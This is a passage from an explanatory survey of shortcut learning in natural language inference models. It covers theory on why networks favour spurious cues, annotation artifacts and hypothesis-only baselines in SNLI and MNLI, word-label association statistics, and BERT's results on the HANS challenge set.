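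The cue also slows learning of the core feature. By step 30, the gradient on the core feature's weight has dropped from 0.48 to 0.14, because the model already fits most examples using the cue. The weight takes 116 steps to reach a value it would have reached in about 55 if the data had no cue.

### When the core feature catches up

In this example, each feature's contribution eventually settles at the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the cue and ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for the core feature. The core feature ends up with the larger contribution because it is more reliable. If the cue agreed with 99% of the labels, its contribution would settle at 4.60, and the core feature's would never overtake it. That is the right outcome as measured by training loss, since following such a cue makes fewer training errors than following the core feature.

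A model may not learn to rely on the most reliable feature if it can fit the examples where a shortcut fails in some other way. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a cue of size 10 that agreed with 90% of the labels, a core feature of size 1 that agreed with all of them, and 298 noise features. After 50,000 epochs, the classifier had fitted every training example but scored below 40% on test data in which the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

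The noise causes the difference from the two-feature example. Each training example has its own random pattern across the 298 noise features, so the classifier can memorise the hundred or so counterexamples individually. An example's noise pattern has an inner product of about 300 with itself but typically about ±17 with another example's, so memorising one example corrects the classifier's output on it and barely changes its output on the rest. Once the classifier gets the counterexamples right this way, little gradient is left to strengthen the core feature.

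Puli and colleagues prove that this outcome can be permanent. When some linear rule fits the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gets every example right by at least a fixed margin. A large cue needs only a small weight, so a classifier that combines the cue with memorised noise can have smaller weights overall than one that uses the core feature alone. Their theorem requires a large enough cue, few enough counterexamples and enough noise features, but it doesn't require more weights than training examples.

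### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from frequent features to strong ones. It approximates the network's training as training a linear model on fixed features. Malladi and colleagues tested this approximation on RoBERTa, but *Gradient Starvation* computes the features at random initial weights. The strength *s* of a feature is a singular value of the matrix of gradients after each example's row is multiplied by that example's label. The response *z* measures how much the network's output uses the feature.

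For two coupled features with *s*₁ > *s*₂, the main theorem gives

d*z*₂\*/d(*s*₁²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. Making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the network's final use of the weaker one. This is more than the delay in the two-feature example, where the core feature's contribution ends at 3.89 whatever the size of the cue. The theorem adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which makes a weak feature costly to use.

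A small experiment in the same paper shows that the effect can be abrupt. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescent-shaped classes, using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

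The paper also reports results on classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the errors on easy examples from shrinking to nothing, raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average by three points. We would expect this if vanishing gradients were the cause, though the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

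The paper also tested coloured digits, but the result is less clear evidence of starvation. Because of random label noise, the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while its colour predicted 80% to 90%. Colour was the better predictor, as with the 99% cue, so a network could learn to rely on it without starvation.

Other researchers call the size of a feature its availability. In simulations in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks favored the more available of two equally predictive features, and could even favor a sufficiently available cue over a more predictive core feature. Extra layers and nonlinear activation functions strengthened this bias. In practice, availability is hard to separate from reliability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a cue and the label, and its measure of the cue's availability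 rose with that correlation.

### Simplicity bias

Size describes features that a linear classifier can read directly, but many core features can't be read that way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) ranks features by complexity, defined as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. A 5-slab feature, in which positive and negative examples alternate in five blocks along a line, needs four.

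To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature's values across the test examples and measured how much performance fell. On data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, all perfectly predictive, shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the slabs. They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, in which the weights on a 3-slab feature hardly move from their random starting values.

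The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. When a linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels and several 7-slab features could predict all of them, the networks still used only the linear feature and scored between 94% and 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, higher than the linear feature alone allows. They had presumably memorised the remaining training examples, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did, so learning the slabs would have done little to reduce the training loss.

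Earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic datasets that researchers designed to have features of known complexity. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper provides one for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than sentence encoders.

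### Cues that are harder than the task

If networks prefer easy features, a cue that is harder to learn than the core feature should do little damage. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim and calls such cues benign. It defines a cue as harmful to a model if breaking the cue's correlation with the label in the training data makes the task harder for that model.

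Their main measure of difficulty is *prediction depth*. At each layer of the network, they compare an input's vector with those of the training examples, and the most similar examples vote on the label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote no longer changes. A dataset's difficulty is the average over its examples, so a low number means that the vote stops changing in the early layers for most examples.

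They tested the claim by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images made of two stacked pictures. The bottom half was the core feature and the top half was the cue. After training, they blanked out the cue. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

| Core feature | Accuracy after training with a harder cue | Accuracy after training with an easier cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | 99.0%, aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 50.8%, handwritten digits (2.2) |
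| Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3%, aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 50.5%, handwritten digits (2.2) |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5%, aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 68.8%, characters with a white patch (1.1) |

With the cue in place, all of these networks scored about 99% or more, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal any reliance on it. The middle column also shows that blanking half the image does no harm in itself. The last result in the table varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 20 points).

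Both halves of each picture predicted the label perfectly, so the experiment separates the effect of ease from that of reliability. This also limits the claim that *only* easier cues become shortcuts, because a cue can carry information that an imperfect core feature lacks. Using the cue then lowers the training loss, however hard the cue is to learn. In the two-feature example, the cue's final contribution is 2.20 whether its size is 3 or 0.3, but the smaller cue takes longer to reach it.

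### A theorem for a network that learns its own features

The analysis in *Gradient Starvation* keeps the features fixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that has to learn the core feature. Each input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 exactly when the first two values differ. This is the XOR (exclusive or) function, and neither value alone predicts the label.

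Contradiction works in a similar way. Let *x*₁ record whether the woman in the premise takes money for her bamboo sticks, and let *x*₂ record whether she does in the hypothesis. The sentences contradict each other when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. *x*₃ would correspond to the word "not", and it agrees with the label except in the counterexamples, which make up a share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

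The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for any negative input), and both layers train at once from small random weights. Each step uses a batch of fresh examples (online minibatch SGD), so the network can't benefit from memorising counterexamples.

The theorem covers correlations so strong that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. With suitable settings for width, batch size and starting scale, and after about log(*d*)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network satisfies with high probability

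accuracy on majority examples ≥ 1 − *d*^(−*C*), accuracy on counterexamples ≤ *d*^(−*C*)

for some large constant *C*. For long inputs the network is almost always right where the cue is right and almost always wrong where it is wrong. An earlier proof had shown that a comparable amount of training is enough to learn XOR when the cue is absent.

The proof splits each unit's weights into a part that reads the cue, a part that helps to compute XOR, and the rest, and follows their growth:

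1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's cue weight takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that all units pass on the cue in the right direction.
2. While the outputs are still small, the error is close to ½ on every example, as at the start of the two-feature example. The cue part and the XOR part both grow by a roughly constant percentage per step, but the push that gets the XOR part started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. With 10,000 input values, that is a factor of 100.
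3. Once the cue dominates, the majority examples have large margins and small errors. The growth of the XOR part shrinks exponentially with the average margin, so it stays suppressed for the rest of training.

The last phase is the only one that needs vanishingly rare counterexamples. If λ is constant, the cue part grows until the counterexamples balance the majority, at a margin of γ\* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 10% this is 2.20, the cue's final contribution in the two-feature example. LaBonte and Muthukumar then simplify the network to a single idealised unit and estimate that the XOR part catches up at time

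τ\* = ln(√γ\*/ε) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ\*)

where ε is the size of the XOR part when the cue has settled, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With ε = 0.01, τ\* is about 13 for 10% counterexamples and 59 for 1%. Making counterexamples ten times rarer makes the wait nearly five times longer.

They don't prove this for a whole network. In their simulations with 100 input values, the XOR part stayed heavily suppressed at λ = 10%. With a larger share of counterexamples, several units learned it at around step 500, while others continued to respond to the cue.

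### Preferences that change during training

Both examples of late catching-up suggest that a model's reliance on a cue changes during training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, in *Bias in Motion* (NeurIPS 2024), worked out the timing of such changes exactly for a linear classifier trained with squared loss and fresh examples at every step. Their data form two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, and a fixed linear rule determines the labels. Most points in one cloud have the same label, so a point's cloud is a useful cue to its label.

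The classifier aligns with the cue on a timescale of 1/(η(*v* + Δ)) and with the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, *v* measures the distance between the clouds, and Δ measures their spread. In one example, *v* is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier aligns with the cue about 160 times faster than with the true rule. The cue alone classifies 90% of the points correctly. The classifier aligns almost perfectly with the cue before moving away from it and learning the true rule.

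When the two clouds also differ in size, spread and labelling rule, the group on which the classifier does better can change twice. At first it is the group with the more lopsided labels, which favours large, compact groups. Then it is the group with the greater spread, and finally the one with the larger product of spread and share of the data. Jain and colleagues reproduced such reversals with small networks on rotated digits and saw one on colour photographs. Some retraining methods use the early phase of training to find counterexamples, and these reversals suggest that the timing matters.

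### From random weights to BERT

In all of this theory, the model starts from zero or random weights, or its features are computed with fixed random weights. BERT starts from pretrained weights, so applying these results to it is an extrapolation.

The most important assumption is about which features are large or simple at the start. In the XOR theorem, the network learns the cue first because a random network has no unit that compares *x*₁ with *x*₂. A pretrained encoder may already have a direction in its vectors that represents whether two statements contradict each other. The classifier on top could then use the contradiction as easily as it uses "not", and the √*d* handicap would disappear. The number of straight pieces that a feature needs in the raw input would no longer be a good guide to how hard it is to learn.

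In the two-feature example, pretraining corresponds to changing the features' sizes. If the core feature had size 2.74 instead of 1, its contribution would grow as fast as the cue's at the first step. At size 3, its contribution would be larger from the start, and the long period of 0% accuracy on counterexamples would never occur. Pretraining could just as well enlarge the cue. Researchers can't tell from the theory which has happened in BERT, so they have to measure extractability in the encoder itself.

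The assumption of fixed features is also doubtful for NLI, since Malladi and colleagues found that it did not hold for some tasks, including MNLI and SNLI.

BERT's optimiser, Adam, also changes the arithmetic. It rescales each weight's step, so both weights in the example would move by the same amount at the first step. The cue's lead would fall from 7.5 to 3, the ratio of the two features' sizes. The cue would still be ahead, despite being the less reliable feature.

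In fine-tuning, errors still shrink on examples the model already gets right, because this effect follows from the loss function, which is the same whether the weights are random or pretrained. Rare counterexamples also remain a weak signal, for the same reason as in the theory. In Sagawa and colleagues' MNLI training set, only about one in four batches of 32 contains an entailment pair with negation.

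A model fine-tuned for several epochs can also memorise examples, which the XOR theorem excludes. In Sagawa and colleagues' long MNLI run, the extra epochs barely changed BERT's worst-group accuracy. That accuracy should have improved if the core feature had only needed more time, as in the two-feature example. The result looks more like that of Puli and colleagues, whose classifier memorised the remaining counterexamples individually. However, hard or ambiguous examples in the worst group could produce the same plateau.

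## Counting label cues in the training data

In the two-feature example, the classifier's final rule depended on how often each feature agreed with the label. In a real dataset, researchers can count how often a word appears with each label without training BERT. The counts show how much a shortcut based on that word could help predict the labels.

### How writing habits become cues

Many of the workers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI relied on a few strategies, which left patterns that Gururangan and colleagues call *annotation artifacts*. To write an entailed sentence, workers often made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall". For a contradiction, they used a negation word or changed the activity. "Sleeping" is a cue for contradiction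 in SNLI because it rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

Hypothesis length is also a cue. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

The instructions to SNLI's crowd workers probably made these label cues more common. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the sample neutral. "Animal", "outdoors" and purpose clauses later became cues in the workers' own sentences.

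Individual writers' habits could matter too, since a few hundred people wrote all of MNLI. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, added the writer's ID to each MNLI example, and BERT's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. They also tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 workers, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split.

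To check whether those writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the examples by each of the most productive writers into the training set. Accuracy on those writers' remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and another question-answering dataset, but barely changed on MNLI. So MNLI's cues seem to be mostly habits that its writers shared, and a test set written by new people would probably contain them too.

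*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with the contradiction label in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

### Classifiers that get only the hypothesis

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier that gets only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label. A *partial-input baseline* tests this by training a classifier on part of each example. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word.

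| Test data | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Recurrent network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, training genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Cues in the hypothesis could account for roughly two fifths of BERT's gain over always guessing the most common label on MNLI. The smaller BERT scores 84.6%, which is 49 points above that baseline, and the hypothesis-only classifiers score 18 to 20 points above it. The share is larger on SNLI. The best published model in Poliak and colleagues' comparison scored 89.3%, or 55 points above the baseline, and their hypothesis-only network scored 35 points above it.

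Using the same model for both scores would be better. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) did this with RoBERTa on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model compares a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and chooses among three labels. RoBERTa scored 61.5% with the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence as well. If guessing gives 33%, the claims alone account for about half of its improvement over guessing.

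These shares are not strict bounds, and they can be too low because some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A program that predicted entailment for every such hypothesis would be right about 96% of the time, but a hypothesis-only classifier can't use this cue because it doesn't see the premise.

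The shares can also be too high, because a classifier may legitimately get a label right from the hypothesis by using some knowledge of the world. One of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets asks whether a participant in an event was sentient, and their classifier correctly accepted "experts" and rejected "the campaign" without the premise. Such knowledge seems to matter less on FEVER. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports that a claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones. Both scores are far above chance, so most of the signal didn't depend on knowing beforehand what the words meant.

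Even an exact figure would only be the accuracy that cues *could* supply. BERT may label the same examples correctly by comparing the sentences.

A baseline that fails is also hard to interpret. On four of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, the hypothesis-only network did no better than always choosing the most common label. One of these was SICK, which has 10,000 pairs. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted SICK's labels. Without the premise, the network could not use word overlap, and it evidently did not use negation either. More recent work uses stronger classifiers for this test. For instance, the hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) is built on ELECTRA, a pretrained encoder.

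Grammar can also be a cue, not just individual words. In a dataset whose hypotheses came from automatic paraphrasing, Poliak and colleagues found that bad grammar indicated the label. They read 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 correctly labelled as not entailed, and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

### Three statistics for one word

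A partial-input baseline measures the total effect of the cues in one part of the input. To find individual cues, researchers score how strongly each word is associated with each label. Suppose a training set has 9,000 examples, 3,000 for each of three labels, and "never" occurs in 200 of them, 150 of which are labeled contradiction. If the word were unrelated to the label, only about 67 of the 200 would be labeled contradiction.

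**Local mutual information (LMI)** multiplies the share of all examples that have both the word *w* and the label *l* by the logarithm of how much the word raises the label's probability:

LMI = *p*(*w*, *l*) × ln(*p*(*l*|*w*)/*p*(*l*)) = (150/9,000) × ln(0.75/0.333) = 0.0135

The logarithm on its own is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It gives a very high score to a word that occurs only once. Gururangan and colleagues used PMI but added 100 to all the counts to rank rare words lower. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* used LMI instead, also to keep rare words from ranking too high.

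**The z-statistic** measures how far the share of contradictions among the examples with "never" lies from one third, in standard errors:

*z* = (0.75 − 0.333)/√(0.333 × 0.667/200) = 12.5

**The odds ratio** divides the odds of a contradiction with the word by the odds without it. The odds are 150 to 50, or 3, with "never" and 2,850 to 5,950, or 0.48, without it, so the ratio is 6.3.

Each statistic favours a different kind of word. The table adds two more invented words to the same dataset, one rare and one very common.

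| Word | Examples | Contradictions | LMI | *z* | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 20 | 19 (95%) | 0.0022 | 5.9 | **38** |
| "never" | 200 | 150 (75%) | 0.0135 | **12.5** | 6.3 |
| "the" | 4,000 | 1,600 (40%) | **0.0324** | 8.9 | 1.7 |

The odds ratio is highest for the word with the strongest link to the label, however rare it is. LMI is highest for "the", which shifts the probabilities only a little but appears in almost half of the data. The z-statistic falls between the two, because it grows with the square root of the word's frequency.

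The z-statistic also grows with the size of the dataset. With 100 times as many examples in the same proportions, "never" would have a *z* of 125, while its LMI and odds ratio would stay the same. So *z* measures how sure we can be that an association is real, and a weak association can have a large *z*. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to SNLI with a strict correction for its 28,000 different words, which put the threshold at a *z* of about 5. At that threshold, a word that occurs 10,000 times counts as an artifact if 36% of its occurrences share a label. The words with the highest *z* for neutral were "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment was "there".

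LMI is probably the most useful of the three measures for studying convergence speed. Consider a linear classifier with one weight per word, all starting at zero. At the first step, the size of the gradient on a word's weight for contradiction is the number of contradictions containing the word, minus a third of all examples containing it, divided by the size of the dataset. This is 0.030 for "the", 0.009 for "never" and 0.001 for "nobody", and LMI ranks the three words in the same order. A rare cue therefore contributes little to the early fall in the loss, even if it predicts the label almost perfectly. BERT is not a linear classifier on words, so how easily it can extract each word from its vectors also matters.

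Cues in real data can be weaker than the "never" in the invented example. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction in MNLI. If the three labels were equally common, about 59% of the examples containing "never" would be contradictions.

### Should any single word predict the label?

All three statistics compare a word with a baseline in which it carries no information about the label. Gardner and colleagues argue that this baseline is also what a good dataset should look like. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

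1. Context can change what any word contributes to the meaning of a text. A review can contain "amazing" in a negated or sarcastic sentence.
2. A competent reader therefore doesn't infer the label from one word alone.
3. A dataset for testing or teaching language understanding shouldn't reward a model for doing so.
4. Given any single word, then, every label should be equally likely.
5. Any correlation between a single word and a label is therefore spurious.

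They call a task that meets the fourth condition a *competency problem* and show why people rarely manage to write data for one. In their model, a writer draws examples from an ideal pool with two equally common labels, but throws away a share *r* of the examples that combine a certain word with the negative label. Of the remaining examples with that word, a share of 1/(2 − *r*) are positive. If *r* is one half, two thirds are positive. More data from the same writer doesn't help, because the share stays the same and only the statistical evidence for it grows.

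Having more people write the examples weakens label cues if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if the habits come from shared instructions, as they seem to in MNLI and SNLI.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that some words ought to predict the label. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not, so the label is invariant only to the first word. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

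He then works out what it would take for no word to be informative, using a small grammar that builds sentences from a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Reviewers would have to praise pizza and sushi equally often, negation would have to be equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, and exactly half of all sentences would have to be negated. If only 10% of both favourable and unfavourable sentences were negated, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" would be favourable, and it would be odd to blame that on a biased writer.

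The weak point in the argument is the step from 3 to 4. One word doesn't settle the label, but that doesn't mean the word should carry no information about it. Gardner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to sort reviews, and say it must be controlled for only if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. That rule is defensible for designing a test, but less convincing as a definition of "spurious".

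Balancing is hard to carry through even as a design rule. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from, just as it would in the XOR task, where the pair of values is the core feature. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some imperfect correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy when they receive a gift, and a model that has learned this has a sensible default when the text doesn't state how the person feels.

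These objections don't refute the narrower claim that, if single words predict a test set's labels, a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can combine words. A word that predicts the label may also be a spurious cue. Eisenstein agrees that a word must correlate with the label to be a spurious cue, but he thinks that only knowledge of the task can show whether a correlated word is one.

Negation in NLI is an awkward case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates spurious features that are irrelevant to the label, such as "pizza", from those the label depends on, such as "amazing". "Not" is in the second group, since deleting it from the bamboo-stick hypothesis changes the right answer. Only the frequency of "not" in contradictions is irrelevant to the task, so training a model to ignore the word would be a mistake.

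### Counts describe the data, not the model

Models learn different things from MNLI, even though its cue counts are the same for every model. Ravuru and Srivastava found, for example, that RoBERTa ignores some of the contradiction cues that BERT relies on.

The counts are still somewhat related to what models predict. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. The high group raised the predicted probability of the label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A one-word input is very unnatural, as they admit, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) also reports that words strongly linked to a label contributed more to models' predictions than random words did. Both results are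 averages over many words, so they don't show whether a model uses any particular one.

### Audits of newer datasets

Some later datasets have far fewer cues, mainly, it seems, because of how people collected the text. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, reports 58% accuracy from claims alone, against 56% for always guessing the most common label. *AmbiFC* (2021) turned real questions into claims instead of asking workers to alter facts. A BERT model given only the claims scored 71.7%, against 68.6% for the most common label. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) collected claims through a game and found none of the word pairs that mark false claims in FEVER, such as "is only" and "did not".

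Benchmarks for large language models also contain label cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) describes simple classifiers that predict benchmark answers from single words and word pairs in the prompts. Ravuru and Srivastava found label cues in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers used to test reward models, which score language model output.

Language models can write text with much stronger label cues than crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 93% of SNLI's. But BERT could predict 86% to 96% of the labels from the models' hypotheses alone, compared with 72% for SNLI.

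The models were far more repetitive than people. GPT-4 most often contradicted a photo caption by saying that someone was swimming in a pool, and "swimming" appears in about a third of its contradictions. A simple classifier using just ten words as features scored above 60% on each of the three generated datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. "There" strongly indicated entailment in the Mistral and GPT-4 datasets, possibly because those models copied it from the example in the instructions, as the crowd workers seem to have done with "outdoors".

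Filtering such text only partly removes the label cues. In *FinNLI* (2025), a financial dataset with hypotheses written by a Llama model, "might" had a *z* of 57 for the neutral label before filtering and 26 afterwards.

Proebsting and Poliak fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone for one epoch, about 8,350 steps, at the usual learning rate of 2e-5. It reached 72% on SNLI and up to 96% on the generated data. This shows that BERT can learn hypothesis cues well within the time that ordinary fine-tuning takes, but not that it relies on them when it also has the premise.

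## Tests on examples where the cue gives the wrong answer

To find out whether a trained model relies on a cue, researchers can test it on examples where the cue gives the wrong label. They call a test set built for this purpose a *challenge set*. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for NLI.

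### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI follow one or more of three word-overlap rules, which they called heuristics. For each rule, the table gives one sentence pair on which it works and one on which it fails.

| Heuristic | Predict entailment if... | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
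| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The artist and the student called the judge." → "The student called the judge." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

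Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. To keep the three categories separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each category any pair that also fit a narrower heuristic.

The sentences in HANS come from templates. One template has the form "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", and its hypothesis attaches the verb to the wrong noun. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, and in half of them the premise entails the hypothesis.

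The vocabulary mostly describes people and things they do to each other, so that swapping the nouns still gives a plausible sentence. "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as believable as the reverse, whereas a model could reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the required grammatical patterns.

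HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. The distinction between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

A classifier that always follows the lexical overlap heuristic gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong, which gives it 50% overall. A classifier that guesses at random also gets 50%. The overall score can't distinguish them, so the scores for each label matter more.

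### BERT's original scores

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. They also tested three models without BERT's pretraining. SPINN, a network that combines words in the order given by a sentence's parse tree, did best of the three on the non-entailed pairs.

| HANS pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, BERT | 95% | 99% | 98% |
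| Not entailed, BERT | **16%** | **4%** | **16%** |
| Not entailed, SPINN | 2% | 6% | 11% |

BERT predicted entailment for most of the pairs, whatever the right answer was. Its average accuracy over the six categories was about 55%, which would look like guessing if the results were not separated by label.

Scores vary more across individual templates. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got about half right on clauses that follow words like "if" or "unless". A model that applied one rule to every overlapping pair would have scored zero on all of these, so BERT had learned some exceptions.

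People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The HANS figure excludes roughly half the workers, whom McCoy and colleagues removed for failing simple control questions. But the remaining workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so their mistakes did not favour entailment as BERT's did. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

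### Too few counterexamples in MNLI

The low scores show that BERT tends to predict entailment when the overlap is complete, but not why. BERT may have relied on an easier cue instead of a core feature that the training data supported. Or the training data may have contained too few relevant examples for BERT to learn the difference between the two.

McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in MNLI that fit and contradict each heuristic:

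| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (includes the next two) | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence (includes the next one) | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second cue, by predicting contradiction whenever only the premise is negated. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702 as evidence against the heuristic, or about one pair in every 96 batches of 32.

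There is also evidence that BERT had the grammatical knowledge it needed. An earlier study had found that the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had removed this ability. They concluded that the MNLI examples were not enough to teach BERT how this knowledge bears on entailment.

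To test this, they added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% in all six categories, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed. BERT could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some left out of training. It got 100% on subject-object swaps it had never seen. When they left out the entailed passives, though, it got 0% on them, probably because the remaining passive examples all had the other label. BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut, treating passives as not entailed.

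Failure on HANS could mean that core features are hard to extract from BERT, or that they are easy to extract but the model got almost no training signal to use them on overlapping pairs.

HANS also shows little about where most of BERT's MNLI accuracy comes from. Only 2,419 training pairs, about 0.6% of MNLI, have complete lexical overlap, so labeling such pairs by overlap alone can't explain BERT's score of 84%. A graded version of the cue, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, would apply to many more pairs. HANS can't measure how much BERT relies on that version, because all its pairs have complete overlap.

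### A mirrored test set for arguments

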